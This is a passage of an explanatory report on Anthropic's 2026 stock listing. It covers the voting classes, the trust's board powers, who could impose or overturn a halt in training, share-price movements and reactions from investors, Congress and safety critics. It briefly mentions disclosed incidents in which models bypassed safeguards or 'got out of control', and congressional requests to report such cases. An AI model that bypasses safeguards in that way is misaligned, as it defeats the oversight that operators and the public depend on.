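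A deadlock among the co-founders could change the result of the vote. Suppose three favoured the halt, three opposed it and one abstained, while 60% of Class A votes supported the resolution. Class F votes would split in the same proportion as Class A, and the resolution would pass with 60%.

The shareholders also could not replace the board. The co-founders' 50.1% of the vote decides three seats, and the trust fills the other four under its Class T rights. A shareholder lawsuit would have to overcome the legal protection for informed, disinterested directors, and the purpose stated in the charter would give the board a good defense on the merits.

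The board is the main threat to Amodei's halt in training. If the trust's four directors concluded that the halt was doing more harm than good, they could tell him to resume training and dismiss him if he refused. The trust's purpose makes that unlikely, but its directors must also consider shareholders' interests.

Investors could still respond to the halt by selling their shares, which would hurt employees who hold stock and make it harder to raise money later. Suppliers also have influence through their contracts. Rijo found that Google can tie some of its promised funding to revenue targets, and Zinner reported that $10 billion of Google's financing remained available after the offering, subject to conditions. A halt that delayed a new model could make a revenue target harder to reach.

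Anthropic would also still have to pay for computing during a halt, at an average of nearly $18 billion a quarter in the year from 30 September. It could afford to wait, because the share sale raised more than six times that quarterly amount and it could use some of the idle machines to serve customers. Suppliers could make a halt uncomfortable, but Zinner found no evidence that any had used its contractual rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

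Management therefore wins this dispute, provided that the board and at least four co-founders stay on its side.

### If the trust wants a halt and the co-founders do not

The trust can't itself order a halt to training. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic explicitly denied the trustees authority over daily management and strategy in the S-1. They can give advice, and the company has to tell them before it takes certain major steps. Under the charter that applied before the listing, these steps included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Continuing an ordinary training run is not obviously one of them.

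The trustees would have to work through the directors they elect. If all four seats were filled and all four directors favoured a halt, they would win the board vote four to three. They could then instruct Amodei to stop training and replace him if he refused. The co-founders couldn't use their 50.1% to block the halt at this point, because shareholders don't vote on board decisions.

An empty seat could reverse the result of a vote to halt training. In early October the board had only three directors elected by the trust, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, because a fourth had resigned in May. If those three voted for a halt and the other three directors voted against it, the vote would be tied. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so Amodei could have defeated the halt. Anthropic adopted a new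 charter for the listing that may have changed this rule.

Filling the vacancy would give the trust its majority, though Zinner reported that one of its four seats requires an additional approval. The trust can also remove directors it has elected. If one of them voted against the halt, the trustees could replace that director, but the replacement would owe the same three-way duty and could vote the same way.

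Even a victory on the board might not settle the dispute. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees would presumably do this with their Class E stock, which carries a vote on specified protections in the company's structure. Rijo reported that employees who join a competitor lose this stock, so they would also lose their vote.

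The override probably changes the trust's powers or the trust itself rather than cancelling a single decision, because Class F carries no vote on the trust's directors. Before the listing, loops found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement. A three-month halt might end before the co-founders could organise a vote.

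Anthropic's employees might not need a formal vote to influence the decision. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him four days later after employees threatened to leave and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, but the episode shows that a board's legal authority may count for little if the staff are ready to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also have a formal vote on some matters.

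The trust should therefore win this dispute at first if its directors are united and its seats are filled. But the co-founders and most employees would probably win in the end if they were determined to continue training.

### Does the structure protect costly safety decisions?

The main advantage of this voting structure is that an investor who bought every share available to the public still couldn't force Anthropic to resume training, because they would lose the general vote. Amodei can therefore give up a quarter's growth for safety without worrying that shareholders will replace the directors, as chief executives at most listed companies would have to.

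Some of this protection would remain after the co-founders leave. Once Class F disappears, Class A holders would control the general vote, but the trust would keep its majority of board seats as long as it held Class T. KSL reported that the board would also be divided into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to replace directors.

Investors in companies that give them fewer votes have generally not done badly. Lichtenberg cited figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with several classes of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Weak voting rights may not have caused the better returns, because the most sought-after companies can most easily persuade investors to accept them. The figures are also little guide to how investors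 would fare if a company gave up profit on purpose.

### Who can check the co-founders?

*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) noted that any four of the seven can direct the Class F share, so four people can control the general vote. Two of the seven, the Amodeis, also sit on the board. Anthropic told buyers of Class A stock that they generally couldn't affect any shareholder vote or board election, "regardless of how they vote".

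The co-founders could use the same protection to keep training when they should stop. Public shareholders worried about a dangerous model would be as powerless as those worried about revenue, and people who own no shares would have even less influence. The trust is therefore the only strong formal check on the co-founders, and its strength depends on how easily they and the employees could override it.

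It also depends on whether the trustees would recognise a reason to stop. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees is known mainly for research on AI safety, which supports his view. They could rely on outside experts, but would have to judge whom to believe while the company's own researchers were telling them the model was safe. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the co-founders had helped choose the first trustees.

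*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, identifies only three companies that put guardians of a mission above their investors (Fortune, 2026). They are the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose arrangement ended in open conflict with its parent company; OpenAI; and Anthropic. Two earlier cases are too few to predict what will happen at Anthropic, but in both of them the guardians struggled to enforce their formal powers.

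OpenAI has since made one of those powers more explicit. Stokel-Walker reported that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust. If that committee had a written right to stop a training run, the trust's directors could act without first winning a vote of the full board.

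## How did investors and critics respond?

Three weeks after the break-ins and the training delay appeared in the public filing, investors bought more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell, at a higher price than it had planned. The share price then swung widely, but there is no good evidence that the safety disclosures caused any of the movement. Several Democrats in Congress demanded answers from the company, and some of its former allies in AI safety publicly turned against it.

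### What investors thought Anthropic was worth

In May, Anthropic's last private funding round valued it at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Expectations then rose quickly, and before the public filing a valuation of $2 trillion seemed possible, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*. By late October, press reports put the likely figure nearer $1.5 trillion, and the price range of $70 to $78 a share implied slightly less. The final price of $83 brought the value back to about $1.5 trillion. That was 55% more than in May, though the new value included more than $100 billion from the share sale.

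Technology shares fell on the day trading began, with the Nasdaq Composite index down 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Anthropic still opened 34% above the offering price, briefly reaching the $2 trillion valuation people had hoped for, but lost half of that gain by the close. Within days the shares traded as low as $73.85, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026).

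| Moment in 2026 | Share price | Approximate value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price range before the sale | $70 to $78 | $1.3 to $1.4 trillion |
| Offering price, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.8 trillion |
| Close, 24 November | $81.91 | $1.5 trillion |
| Lowest trade, late November | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion |
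| Close, 27 November | $91.88 | $1.7 trillion |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $1.9 trillion |
| Record high, 3 December | $123.18 | $2.2 trillion |

The values in the table are fully diluted, meaning they count about 18.1 billion shares, including those the company has promised to employees and others but not yet issued. Some news reports count only the roughly 13.2 billion shares that already exist, and mixing the two methods can mislead. Anthropic's share price fell only 5% between the first day's close and the last close before Nolan's article of 28 November, but she wrote that the company's value had slipped from $1.76 trillion on the first day to nearer $1 trillion. Her first figure is fully diluted, and the second probably counts only existing shares.

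### Did the safety disclosures move the price?

Expectations fell from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion at about the time of the public filing. The four break-ins disclosed there could explain the fall only if investors had overlooked them until they read the prospectus, because Anthropic had already described all four by 9 September and people were still talking about $2 trillion in October.

Investors first learned of the training delay from a document that also showed the company's enormous computing commitments. Third-quarter revenue became known at about the same time and disappointed some investors. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, that this news lowered Anthropic's value by about 4%.

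Technology shares were also falling. The Nasdaq Composite and the S&P 500 fell in both October and November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost more than a quarter of its value in November. When investors pay less for the whole industry, they will probably pay less for Anthropic too, regardless of how its models behaved in a security test.

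### What would a sound test need?

Economists usually measure the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They estimate how the share would have moved without the news, based on how it normally moves with comparable companies, and subtract that from the actual movement. If a company's shares fall 6% on a day when economists would have expected a 2% fall, the abnormal return is −4%. That would be a striking fall for a share that normally moves 1% a day, but unremarkable for one that often moves 10%.

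The method works only if the news is a surprise, its release time is known, and nothing else important happens to the company at that moment. It also needs a record of ordinary trading, preferably several months long.

None of Anthropic's disclosures meets all these conditions. The July and September accounts of the break-ins were surprising and had clear dates, but the company had no listed shares then. Amazon, which owned about a seventh of Anthropic after the offering, did have listed shares, but a 5% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon only about $10 billion, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement in a company of that size. Prediction markets might be more useful. Anyone with the price records could check how these markets moved in the hours after Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July, as Mowshowitz did for the third-quarter revenue.

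Anthropic also has few comparable companies. OpenAI is the closest match, but it is private, and its value partly depends on Anthropic's. MarketWatch cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, partly because Anthropic had sold its shares for less than expected.

### The rise on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay to the next model's pretraining. The gain was worth about $260 billion. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% that day and Nvidia 1.37%, so almost all of the gain was specific to Anthropic.

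The gain also lasted at least three days. On 3 December the shares reached a record $123.18, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The article gives $119.68 as that day's closing price, but it was published about three hours before trading ended, so this was probably an early-afternoon price.

Europa Press' *Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa* (2026) presented the rise as the market's reaction to Amodei's safety message. If that is right, it supports his "race to the top" strategy, in which Anthropic would prove that responsible practices are possible and market forces would then push its competitors to adopt them. Anthropic's value rose by $260 billion on the day it delayed a model, which seems to make it a good example for them to follow.

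But other good news about Anthropic came out that day. In *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), the Chinese financial site 金融界 explained the early part of the rise without mentioning the delay. It cited rumours that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations, and a forecast by the analyst Jeff Pu that annualised revenue had grown by about 10% that month. MarketWatch reported that investors were also waiting for a cybersecurity announcement from the company.

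The delay doesn't explain the timing of the gains very well either. The shares gained 10.98% on the previous trading day, Friday 27 November, before Amodei announced anything. On Monday they were up roughly 7% when the market opened, Nolan reported, and Amodei's essay was already public by then. More than half of the day's gain therefore came later, although investors usually react to a public announcement within minutes.

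The rise was also too large for the delay to explain on its own. If investors cared only about the risk of a disaster that would wipe out Anthropic's value, then to justify a rise of about 14% more than the market's, they would have had to believe that the chance of such a disaster was at least one in eight and that a six-week delay had removed it completely.

Some of the rise may still have been a response to the essay. But Amodei also used the essay to propose a law that would slow Anthropic's competitors, so investors who liked the essay may not have been rewarding the delay.

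Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, didn't expect the training delay to have "material impacts" on revenue. He wrote that investors already expected short delays from Anthropic, given its record, but added that a longer delay could change his view.

The six-week delay didn't visibly hurt the share price, though the shares might have risen further without it. The decision due in January could be a better test, particularly if Anthropic extends the delay unexpectedly and announces nothing else that day.

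### What investors and customers did about the incidents

*Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic increased the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million. With the additional shares and the higher price, the basic offering raised about a third more than the original number of shares would have raised at the middle of the price range. The disclosures clearly didn't scare buyers away, though buyers might have paid more without them.

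The investors who held back gave other reasons. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes". He mentioned uncertainty about the size of the market and whether Anthropic had a lasting advantage over competitors. The billionaire investor Ken Fisher advised people to think twice because shares are often cheaper long after a company goes public. Neither mentioned the break-ins in the remarks Krudy reported, although Hobbs also referred to other unknowns without listing them.

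By 1 December at least a dozen analysts recommended buying the shares, three were neutral and none recommended selling, according to FactSet figures that MarketWatch cited. Rob Oliver, of the investment bank Baird, called Anthropic a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears" and told growth investors to buy the shares, citing the company's popularity with businesses and the quick adoption of its new models. These ratings are weak evidence of how analysts viewed the incidents, because analysts rarely recommend selling a company that has just listed.

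October revenue figures show no mass departure of business customers. At the end of the month, three months after Anthropic disclosed the first break-ins, its annualised revenue was about $81 billion, according to 金融界. That was about a fifth above its third-quarter average. Analysts expected revenue of $21.8 billion in the fourth quarter, about 30% more than in the third.

Growth this fast could hide the loss of a few cautious customers. No large business appears to have said publicly that it dropped Claude because of the break-ins. Some customers may have asked for new terms, such as a promise to pay for any damage an agent causes, but such contracts are usually private.

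### Congress and the courts

On 27 October, the day after the public filing, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that she was deeply concerned about the risks Anthropic had disclosed in it. Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. According to *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, she asked whether the company's safety controls were keeping up with its models' abilities and how going public would affect the risks. She also asked about spending commitments that Anthropic couldn't cancel, and how much of its growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it.

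Warren asked Anthropic for answers by 3 November, about two weeks before its shares went on sale. It is unclear whether Anthropic met the deadline. As a member of the minority party, she couldn't force it to reply.

Three House Democrats, Frank Pallone, Zoe Lofgren and Jamie Raskin, wrote to Amodei on the same day. Their letter went to five companies and was about incidents at all of them, not Anthropic's share sale. They asked the companies to list, by 11 November, cases in which a model had got out of control or bypassed safeguards, and to report new cases within 48 hours, or 24 if critical infrastructure was involved.

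That request went much further than California's law, which gives developers 15 days to report and leaves out most incidents that injure nobody. The request would probably have covered all four break-ins. But the letter has no legal force, and a 48-hour limit that starts when a company finds an incident wouldn't have helped with the January break-in, which Anthropic didn't notice until August.

No shareholder appears to have sued over the break-ins or the training delay by early December, and the share price is one likely reason. Investors who paid $83 and still held their shares on 3 December had made a profit, so they had no loss to recover. Those who sold at the lowest price lost only $9.15 a share, and they would also have had to find something false or missing in the prospectus.

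### Criticism from former allies

Anthropic's harshest critics worried more about its plans to use AI to build better AI than about the break-ins. On 19 November, the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety, spoke at the protest. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

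For most of its history, Anthropic had seen people who work on AI safety as some of its closest allies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". His account is a second-hand report of opinion, not evidence about the company's models. Some of these critics make a serious argument that Anthropic has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement. If they are right, a careful company can still make the world less safe by speeding up its less careful competitors.

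Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had tried to show "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and that it remained true to its vision. This doesn't answer the complaint about speed. Amodei came closer in his 30 November essay, where he wrote that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first. According to Ortutay, he also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely.

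The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened without Anthropic. Its caution is a gain if its competitors would have moved just as fast anyway, but the critics have a point if its success made them hurry. Anthropic's record is consistent with both possibilities, so it can't settle the disagreement. Amodei has accepted that recursive self-improvement needs limits, but the waiting period he proposed falls well short of the ban the protesters wanted.

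Others objected to the listing itself. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, argued that Anthropic would now answer to its shareholders first. That is mostly wrong about who holds power, because public shareholders can't replace the board. Ann Lipton, a law professor, was more accurate in an interview with The Verge that Tangermann quoted. She said the co-founders and the trust hold the real power, so outsiders can only decide whether to trust them.

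Before ringing the opening bell on 19 November, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The share price can still put pressure on that commitment, because many of the company's more than 5,000 employees own stock.
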